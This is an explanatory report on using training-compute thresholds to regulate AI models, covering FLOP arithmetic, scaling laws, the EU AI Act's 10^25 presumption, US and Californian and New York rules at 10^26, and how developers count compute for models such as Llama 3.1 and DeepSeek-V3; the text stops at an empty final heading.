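# Training-compute thresholds as a checkable substitute for classifying AI models by capability

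## What a training-compute threshold is and what it stands in for

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation set in law. Developers who use more than that amount to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model take on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The best-known example, in the European Union's AI Act, applies to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models, if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

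Lawmakers want to find the models that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack a computer network, and they use training compute as a stand-in for that ability. An outside body can check how much compute was used to train a model more easily than it can establish what the model can do, but compute is only loosely related to ability.

### FLOP and the size of 10^25

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers that a computer stores in a format much like scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these steps in a training run. Chip makers use nearly the same abbreviation for speed, the number of steps a chip performs per second, and readers often confuse the two. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion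 operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that speed, the chip would take about 53,000 weeks to reach 10^25.

Developers therefore use many chips at once, and faster ones. For the H100, the A100's successor, NVIDIA lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. That figure carries an asterisk, which the University of Tübingen's *H100* specification page explains: it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros, and it halves without it. That leaves about 989 trillion. Chips in a large cluster also lose time waiting for data from one another, so suppose that they reach 40% of their peak. For 10,000 chips the sum is then:

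- 10,000 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second = 9.89 × 10^18 per second at peak
- 40% of that = 3.96 × 10^18 per second
- 10^25 ÷ (3.96 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, assuming a price of $1.80 per H100-hour, which they call rather optimistic. At the same price, renting 10,000 chips for 29 days costs $12 million to $13 million, which is higher because the run takes longer at 40% utilisation. Neither figure includes staff, experiments or failed runs.

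A training run of 10^25 operations was very large when OpenAI trained GPT-4, which outside estimates place above that figure, but it no longer is. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could complete 23 runs of GPT-4's size each month.

### Pre-training, post-training and inference

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts step by step. In pre-training, the long first phase, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text. The model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens (words or parts of words), and the training program adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that came next. In post-training, the later phases, the developer shapes the model's behaviour and reasoning by training it on examples of good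 answers, human preferences or problems with checkable solutions. Inference is the use of the finished model. The parameters stay fixed, but each answer requires more computation.

Pre-training has traditionally taken nearly all the compute. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning, the usual form of post-training, at around 1% of the pre-training amount in most cases, and at 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. A year later, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) reported in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training to improve reasoning, a shift they said they would probably not have anticipated a year earlier. Post-training also does more for capability than its share of the compute suggests. Heim and Koessler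 cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A FLOP in one phase can evidently add far more capability than a FLOP in another, but a total count treats them the same.

### Scaling laws

The reason to expect a link between the number of operations used in training and a model's ability is that models predict text better, in a regular way, as pre-training compute grows. Researchers measure prediction by loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over all the tokens of a text. Lower loss is better, and test loss is the loss on text the developer kept out of training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power law as parameters, data and compute grow. Some of the trends held over more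 than seven orders of magnitude, and architectural details made little difference within a wide range.

The form of the law in most common use, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, restate in other letters, is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. E is the loss that remains however far the developer scales up, and researchers fit A, B, a and b to experiments. Since every piece of data passes through the model, compute C grows in proportion to N × D. A developer with a fixed C must choose between a larger model trained on less text and a smaller model trained on more. With the best choice, the two fractions stay in proportion to each other as C grows, and the loss above E falls in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)). If a and b were both 0.3, for example, the exponent would be −0.15, and each tenfold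 increase in compute would remove about 29% of the loss above E. Repeating the same proportional reduction takes another tenfold increase in compute, which is one reason why thresholds move in powers of ten.

Such curves have predicted real results. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted one to smaller models trained by the same methods with up to 10,000 times less compute. It predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and the prediction was highly accurate.

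The condition "by the same methods" matters because a model's loss also depends on its hyperparameters, the settings that a developer picks before training, such as how far each step moves the parameters. Lourie, Cho and colleagues trained small models under many different hyperparameters. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations per model size, they could not find a scaling law. One appeared with 64 combinations and became accurate with 256. A scaling law therefore describes the best loss that a given amount of compute can achieve, and a developer with poor settings gets a higher loss from the same compute. The effect shrinks as models grow. The share of combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for models with 134 million. Bad tuning therefore probably matters less near a legal threshold, where models are thousands of times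 larger.

The power law is a pattern in past results, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes that it has no settled explanation. Heim and Koessler accept that the pattern may weaken if pre-training comes to matter less or if another method replaces today's neural networks, though they expect any such change to be gradual.

### From loss to capability

A regulator cares about loss only as a sign of what a model can do, and a model's abilities are harder to predict than its loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. The pattern could also depend on the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test,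 one research group's models improved smoothly while another's went up and down, although the two groups had used some of the same training data. The tasks were ordinary benchmarks of reading, knowledge and reasoning, so the 39% can't be used as an estimate for dangerous abilities, but it does show that results on a particular task are often uneven even when loss falls smoothly.

Other work gives more reason to think that capabilities are predictable. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), scores averaged over many subjects follow smooth curves even where scores on single tasks level off or get worse. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) treats task performance as a predictable function of a few observable quantities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that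 accuracy often follows a simple power law in training compute under controlled conditions, but adds that post-training can shift accuracy substantially at the same pre-training compute. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on evidence that models with equal loss have equal capabilities if their pre-training data are the same.

Much of this disagreement depends on what the researchers hold constant. Within one developer's methods and data, compute can be a good predictor of performance. But a regulator has to compare models from rival companies, which use different data and post-training and publish little about either. For that purpose, the summary by Erben and colleagues seems about right. They say that pre-training compute correlates strongly with loss, while total compute correlates weakly with performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. Epoch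 AI, a research institute that keeps a database of models, still calls compute a useful proxy for capability because it is linked to benchmark results. A threshold can identify models that are likely to be strong in general, but compute is least informative about single tasks, such as guiding a novice through growing a pathogen.

### From capability to risk

Heim and Koessler give two reasons why a more capable model tends to be more dangerous. First, people can misuse it for worse purposes, or it may pursue aims that its developer did not intend. Second, it will have more users, who will rely on it more heavily, so its failures will do more damage. A more capable model may also make fewer mistakes, which would reduce the danger, and Heim and Koessler say that the data needed to tell which effect is larger do not exist.

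Much of the risk depends on conditions outside the model, including how many people want to do harm and have the means, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well hospitals, banks and governments withstand an attack. The same model can therefore be a serious danger one year and a minor one a few years later, even though its training compute hasn't changed.

Measuring risk directly would avoid all these proxies, and some industries do it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite American aviation rules, which limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. They consider such limits ideal for AI in principle, but they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide anything alone, and they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability.

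### Classifying models by capability

Capability-based classification sorts models by what tests show they can do, and developers currently do the sorting themselves. Anthropic has assigned its models AI Safety Levels under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties particular capabilities to particular safeguards. OpenAI rates its models by category of risk under its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would regard severe risks as intolerable without adequate mitigation, and they could define those thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors. A company that works this way writes the scale and rates its own models on it. An outsider who doubts the result has to repeat difficult tests, with access that the company controls.

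Biosafety inspectors have an easier task because public authorities publish lists that assign known organisms to risk groups, usually four, with Ebola virus in the highest. An inspector who knows which organism a laboratory keeps can look up its group and then check whether the precautions are adequate. No such list exists for AI models, and one would be hard to compile. Other people have often studied an organism's species for decades, which isn't true of a new model, and the model's developer can change its abilities with another round of post-training.

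### The argument for counting compute

In their abstract, Heim and Koessler name four properties that make training compute suitable for setting thresholds: it correlates with capability and risk, it is quantifiable, developers know it early, and outsiders can verify it. They call the correlation the most important of these and perhaps the most controversial. The computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned it in a 2024 critique.

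The practical advantages are easier to defend. A developer can easily calculate training compute as a single number from the model's specifications or from records of chip use. It can also estimate the number before training starts, because companies plan a run before committing tens of thousands of chips to it, whereas a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. A regulator can therefore ask the developer to protect the parameters from theft while training is still in progress. A cloud company that rents out the chips could help verify the number, since it can see how much computation a customer used without seeing the model's design or data. This kind of verification is more a possibility than an established practice, and Erben and colleagues warn that obtaining the records may require new law or the cloud companies' consent.

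The body of the paper adds two more properties. A compute threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas a developer can deliberately make a model do badly on a test. Training also costs more as compute increases, so the burden falls on rich companies rather than universities and small firms. Both advantages fade as better methods let more developers reach a given capability and cheaper chips let more of them afford a given amount of compute.

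Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk" and would use the threshold only as a first filter. A model that crosses it should come to the regulator's attention and undergo tests and a risk assessment, and the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. They allow a few precautions from the start, such as strong security, provided that the developer can drop them if tests show they are unnecessary. Their principle is that a rough measure should trigger cheap and provisional duties. The EU already applies something similar to online platforms: one with 45 million monthly users must assess the systemic risks it creates, but the number of users does not determine what it must do about them. Koessler also gives compute this limited role in a paper with Schuett and Anderljung.

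A compute threshold can produce two kinds of error. A false positive is a model that the threshold catches although its capability does not warrant it, perhaps because the developer spent 10^25 FLOP on poor data. A false negative is a model that the threshold misses although its capability does warrant attention, perhaps because better methods or intensive post-training made it strong on less compute. Lowering the threshold produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. If the threshold is only a first filter, later tests can clear a false positive, though testing takes work from the developer and the regulator's staff. But unless the law gives the regulator another way to reach the model, a false negative may never be tested, because only crossing the threshold triggers the tests. This favours a low threshold, provided it does not catch more models than the regulator can examine.

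## Writing a compute threshold into law

A legislature that adopts a compute threshold has to choose a number and decide what it stands for, who must act when a model crosses it, and what a company risks by doing nothing. The EU settled these points in five articles of the AI Act. American lawmakers, who began at almost the same time, set a threshold ten times higher and in most cases required less of the companies whose models exceed it.

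### The EU rule, step by step

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules. Article 3 of the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those at least equal to what the best general-purpose models have shown so far, so the standard rises whenever a developer releases a better model. "Systemic risk" is a risk that is specific to such capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. The Commission's examples are easier access to chemical or biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models.

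*Article 51*, in the Commission's edition, classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if technical tools such as benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Under the second paragraph, the law presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The developer may contest the classification, and the Commission may add models below the threshold, but otherwise training compute determines which models are classified as having systemic risk.

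The standard rises as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission amends it. A model trained with slightly more compute than that may by now be well behind the most advanced models, yet the law still presumes that it matches them.

*Article 52*, in the Commission's edition of the Act, requires a developer (a "provider" in the Act's language) to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the requirement, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. The notification must include the information that demonstrates this. The two weeks can begin before the training run does, because training takes a lot of planning and developers allocate the compute in advance. *Recital 112*, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives this as the reason for the early deadline.

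The Act generally does not apply to research and development before a product reaches the market. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers, treats notification as one of several exceptions for models that a developer intends to sell. It adds that the Commission expects to start talking to developers early in the development phase.

Every provider of a general-purpose model already has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A model with systemic risk brings four more duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces from the Act. The provider must:

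- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

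Crossing the threshold also removes an exemption for open-source developers, who otherwise need not supply the technical documentation if they publish their model's parameters under a free licence. The Commission warns that an open-source developer above the threshold may have to deal with the risks before release, because it can do much less about them afterwards.

The threshold is exact, but the duties are written in terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art", which are open to interpretation. A code of practice, which the Commission drew up with outside experts and companies, supplies much of the detail. A company can follow the code to demonstrate compliance, or else it must show the Commission some other adequate means of complying.

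*Article 101* in the Commission's edition sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, for refusing it access to a model it wants to evaluate, and for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request for information. The last ground is important for a compute threshold because the developer supplies the figure. The company has a right to a hearing before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

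### What has applied since August 2025 and August 2026

Developers have had to meet these duties for new models since 2 August 2025. For models already on the market by then, they have until 2 August 2027, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

During the first year the Commission could not enforce the duties. It received information from developers and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures against a risk, issue fines, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission still prefers the dialogues and intends to use the new powers where dialogue isn't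 enough. It also reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the code of practice. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the powers reach any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

The EU amended the Act a few days before those powers began. The amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category defined by a system's purpose, but left the compute threshold, the notification deadline, the four duties and the fines unchanged.

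### Why 10^25

The Act gives no calculation for the 10^25 threshold. The recital that introduces it describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability, according to the state of the art at the time, and calls the number an initial one. The Commission explains in its questions and answers that the threshold should capture models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far.

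EU negotiators seem to have looked for a round number just below the training compute of the strongest models of the day. They reached their political agreement in December 2023, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March. In a public explanation in December, the Commission said that GPT-4, and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini, exceeded the threshold.

Others proposed compute thresholds before the EU adopted one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, traces the idea through proposals made in 2023. In May, OpenAI suggested a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, as a starting point for governing very advanced AI, and Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be the best option. On 30 October, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which Pistillo and colleagues call the first living example of such a threshold.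 The EU's definition of a floating-point operation matches the order's word for word, so the EU probably took at least that part of the Act from the order.

The order's number was 10^26, however, and a factor of ten made a large difference in 2024. Jack Clark, in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, worked out the price of each. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, assumed H100 chips at $2 an hour, 40% of peak speed, and 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast as the 16-bit kind:

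- 2 × 10^15 operations per second × 40% × 3,600 seconds = 2.88 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour
- 10^25 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) = 3.47 million chip-hours, or $6.9 million
- with half as much again for bugs and failed runs, $10.4 million for 10^25 and $104 million for 10^26.

He thought that very few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run, while many had spent more than $10 million, possibly including the French company Mistral. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had anticipated. The Commission, citing a study by Epoch AI, puts the cost of reaching 10^25 higher, at tens of millions of euros. On either estimate, reaching the European threshold costs far less than reaching the American one.

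### The American thresholds

Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. These models are usually much smaller than general language models, and their subject is closer to one of the government's concerns, biological weapons. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal compute threshold has replaced it.

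California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, at first covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators later added a condition that the compute must have cost more than $100 million. They also added a category for anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Before training a covered model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that smaller, specialised models missed by the threshold might be just as dangerous as the expensive ones, and that the bill could therefore give the public a false sense of security.

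Exactly a year later Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, also by Wiener, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. He had apparently been less troubled by the threshold than by the duties attached to it. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more compute than that. The heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

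New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act ended up with nearly the same wording as California's law. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the original text combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. It also covered some models distilled from larger ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the whole of the earlier article and replaces it. Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and adopts California's revenue condition.

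| Rule | Number of operations | Second condition | Consequence | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (federal, 2023) | More than 10^26; more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Reports to the federal government on the model and its safety tests | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | More than 10^26; at least 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Compute cost above $100 million; above $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety plan, shutdown capability and liability | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
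| SB 53 (California, 2025) | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only | Transparency and incident reports; a public safety framework from large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York, as amended in 2026) | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties only | Transparency reports and incident reports within 72 hours; a public safety framework from large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

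The order and both Californian bills count "integer or floating-point operations", while the AI Act counts only floating-point operations. On a literal reading, a developer who trained partly in integer arithmetic would have a smaller total under the AI Act than under the Californian bills.

Adding a cost condition to a compute threshold raises the effective threshold as chips get cheaper. Clark estimates that 10^26 operations cost about $104 million in 2024, including an allowance for failures, so SB 1047's two conditions, 10^26 operations and $100 million, nearly coincided. If the price per operation then halved, a developer would need almost 2 × 10^26 operations to reach $100 million. The law would no longer cover models trained with between 10^26 operations and that amount, even though they would be no safer than before.

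A revenue condition has no such link to the model. It spares small companies the expense of compliance, and an official can check it in audited accounts. But because it measures sales, a well-funded laboratory with no product could train a model far above 10^26 and still escape the heavier duties. The California legislature widened this gap while considering the bill. According to the California State Assembly's *SB 53*, a committee analysis, legislators raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million and dropped independent audits to meet opponents' objections.

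### A presumption or a fixed definition

The EU treats its threshold of 10^25 as a presumption, so a developer above it can try to show that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, and the Commission can apply the rules to a model below it. In California and New York, the threshold of 10^26 is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the laws cover even a mediocre model above it and exclude any model below it, including one that tests show can help to make a weapon.

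A fixed definition is easy to administer, even for a state without a staff of AI scientists, because nobody has to evaluate a model or hear arguments about it. A company can tell from its own records whether the law will apply to it before it buys the chips. California's legislators appear to have wanted that certainty, because they also amended SB 53 to exclude foundation models that do not meet the compute threshold.

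A fixed statutory definition doesn't allow errors to be corrected case by case. Models that are wrongly covered or wrongly exempted stay that way until the legislature changes the statute. The definition also makes the exact count of operations important. A developer has no duties for a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations but must meet all the law's requirements for one trained with 1.01 × 10^26, so a dispute over which operations to include can decide whether those requirements apply.

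A presumption can use a rougher number, but it needs an authority that can judge the arguments. Above 10^25, the developer, which knows the model best and controls access to it, must produce the evidence, while below that number the Commission has to find out about a model and build a case before it can act. Because officials have far less information than the company, the presumption is likely to be better at preventing unnecessary classification than at catching models that fall below the threshold but should be classified. That is a reason for the EU to prefer a low threshold, and it set its threshold at a tenth of the American one.

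### A report or a substantive duty

A law can require a developer above the threshold only to report on its model, or it can require the developer to change how it builds, tests or protects the model. Executive Order 14110 mainly required reporting. Companies had to report their safety tests but did not have to reach any particular result. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to prepare for a shutdown before training began and by letting the state sue over serious harm.

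SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report when it releases a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use among the required contents. The law firm notes that developers publish this information on their websites, whereas the AI Act has them disclose it to regulators. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains.

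Large developers must also publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The text of ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. If a large developer breaks its own framework, the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. Because the state enforces what the company itself wrote, a cautious company may promise little. The analysis mentions these penalties only for large developers, so smaller developers face weaker enforcement of their duties.

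New York adopted much the same scheme with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California's law* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original sums. For a company with billions in revenue, these penalties are much smaller than the EU's 3% of turnover.

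Like Heim and Koessler, Pistillo and colleagues would use a threshold only as a filter that leads to closer scrutiny. The American reporting rules fit that advice easily, because a developer whose model is flagged unnecessarily only has to file a document. The rules are weaker on the closer scrutiny itself, because SB 53 does not require an outside body to examine a model after reading the developer's document.

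The AI Act requires more than a report, but it stays fairly close to the idea of using the threshold as a filter. It requires testing and risk assessment, which are the closer scrutiny a filter should trigger, and how much a developer must mitigate depends on the risks it finds. Cybersecurity is the exception because the developer needs it from the start, before anyone knows what the model can do. That requirement is defensible because a company cannot recover parameters once a thief has copied them. A false positive under the Act still costs money and takes staff time, so the EU needs a way to exempt individual models more than California does.

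### One model under each law

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $800 million expects to use 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose language model. The run would take about 117 days on 10,000 H100 chips at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. By Clark's more optimistic figures, using the chips would cost $28 million, or $42 million with his allowance for failures. The company wants to sell the model in the EU, California and New York.

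The model's training compute is four times the EU threshold. The company knows this from its own plan, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks of settling on the size of the run, probably before training starts. The run passes 10^25 on about day 29, so if the company had not foreseen the total, it would have to notify the Commission by about day 43, with more than two months of training left. The company must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and secure the parameters. If it neglects these duties, it risks a fine of about $24 million, or 3% of its revenue.

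In California, SB 53 imposes no duties for the same model, because its training compute is only 40% of the threshold. The company's revenue does not matter, since the model isn't a frontier model. The same will be true in New York when the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The company would not have had to report this model under Executive Order 14110 while the order stood, and SB 1047 would not have covered it because it fell below both the compute and cost thresholds.

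Small changes to the example alter these results. If the company had trained the model on DNA and protein sequences instead of general text, the same 4 × 10^25 FLOP would have been 400 times the executive order's biological threshold. The EU's presumption might not apply to that model, because a model that can only handle biological sequences may not count as general-purpose. If the company had instead spent the same compute fine-tuning another developer's covered model, SB 1047 would have covered the result, since both the compute and the cost exceed the bill's lower thresholds for fine-tuning.

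Tripling the run to 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP brings the model under both state laws, and with $800 million in revenue the company has all the duties, including publishing a safety framework. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained an identical model would have to produce a transparency report and incident reports under California law, but not a framework. In the EU, the start-up would have the same four duties as the larger company, although under the Act the code of practice should take account of a provider's size in what it must report.

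## Counting the compute used in training

Developers calculate training compute with either of two formulas, one based on chip use and the other on the model's specifications. They must also decide which operations to count, because a company may run experiments, generate training data with a second model and merge several models before it releases one.

### From chips and hours

The hardware method multiplies four quantities. The formula in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is

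C = N × L × H × U

The training compute in FLOP is C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is one chip's peak speed in operations per second, and U is the utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

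One of the Commission's examples is an image generator trained with 200,000 hours of A100 time. At a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, its training used 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5, or about 10^23 FLOP.

The developer's records give the number of chips (N) and the length of training (L). The chip's data sheet gives its peak speed (H), which is about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones. The share of that speed actually used (U) is the hardest to know from outside. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for most language models, so an outsider who has to guess U can be wrong by a factor of three.

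The method works for any training technique, provided the developer controls the chips. It cannot easily separate one activity from another, because utilisation records do not distinguish between programs that share a chip. It also does not count computation on other companies' chips, such as when the developer pays to use a closed model over the internet.

### From parameters and tokens

The second method needs no information about the chips:

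C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. As a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. D counts a token each time the model trains on it. In another of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

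A small model can take more compute to train than a larger one if it is trained on enough text. The Commission calculates 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP for a model with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens, but only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP for one with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens.

The formula leaves out the compute used to relate each token to the others in the same passage, which grows with the length of the passage. The Commission therefore limits the formula to "large" models, which a footnote defines as those whose parameters far outnumber one-twelfth of the tokens in the input. A model with a billion parameters would meet that definition even with an input of many millions of tokens. The definition is probably a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues, whose 2020 paper the footnotes cite for the formula, compared one-twelfth of the input length with the width of the model's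 layers, which is much smaller than the number of parameters.

A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. P should therefore include only the active parameters, which are the ones used to process a given token.

### Two models counted both ways

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, all of them active. According to Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models, the company trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

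6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues also cite a more detailed calculation that accounts for long passages, which made up about 5% of the training. It gives 4.06 × 10^25, so the simple formula's result is only about 6% lower.

Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the same model. At the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43%, which gives 4.2 × 10^25 to 4.7 × 10^25 operations. This is 10% to 25% above the formula's estimate, perhaps because the chip-hours include interruptions and repeated work that the formula leaves out.

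DeepSeek-V3, released later the same year, is a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek's technical report gives 671 billion parameters in total, 37 billion active parameters for each token, and 14.8 trillion training tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold. Someone who put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold, for the same training run.

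DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours for pre-training on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. The H800 has slower links between chips but about the same peak speed in the number formats DeepSeek used. The company did much of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers and some of it in longer formats, which have different peak speeds, so no single peak speed fits the whole run.

| Chip-hours and assumed format | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
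|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, 16-bit | 2.2 × 10^25 | 4.4 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, 8-bit | 4.4 × 10^25 | 8.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 16-bit | 1.9 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 5.7 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 8-bit | 3.8 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Meta trained Llama in 16-bit numbers, so the second row shows the result of choosing the wrong peak speed. At 60% utilisation, that mistake would put Llama above even the American threshold of 10^26. For DeepSeek-V3, the hardware formula gives the same 3.3 × 10^24 as the other formula if utilisation is 35% with H as the 16-bit peak, or 17% with H as the 8-bit peak. When a chip runs operations in two formats at once and they cannot be separated in the records, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the shorter format, accepting that this may overstate the total. Using the 8-bit peak at 60% utilisation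 would put DeepSeek-V3 just above the EU threshold.

The number format changes the estimate of how many operations the chips performed, but the Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. Erben and colleagues give some support for this. They say that a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained in 16-bit numbers with the same number of operations.

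### What the Commission counts

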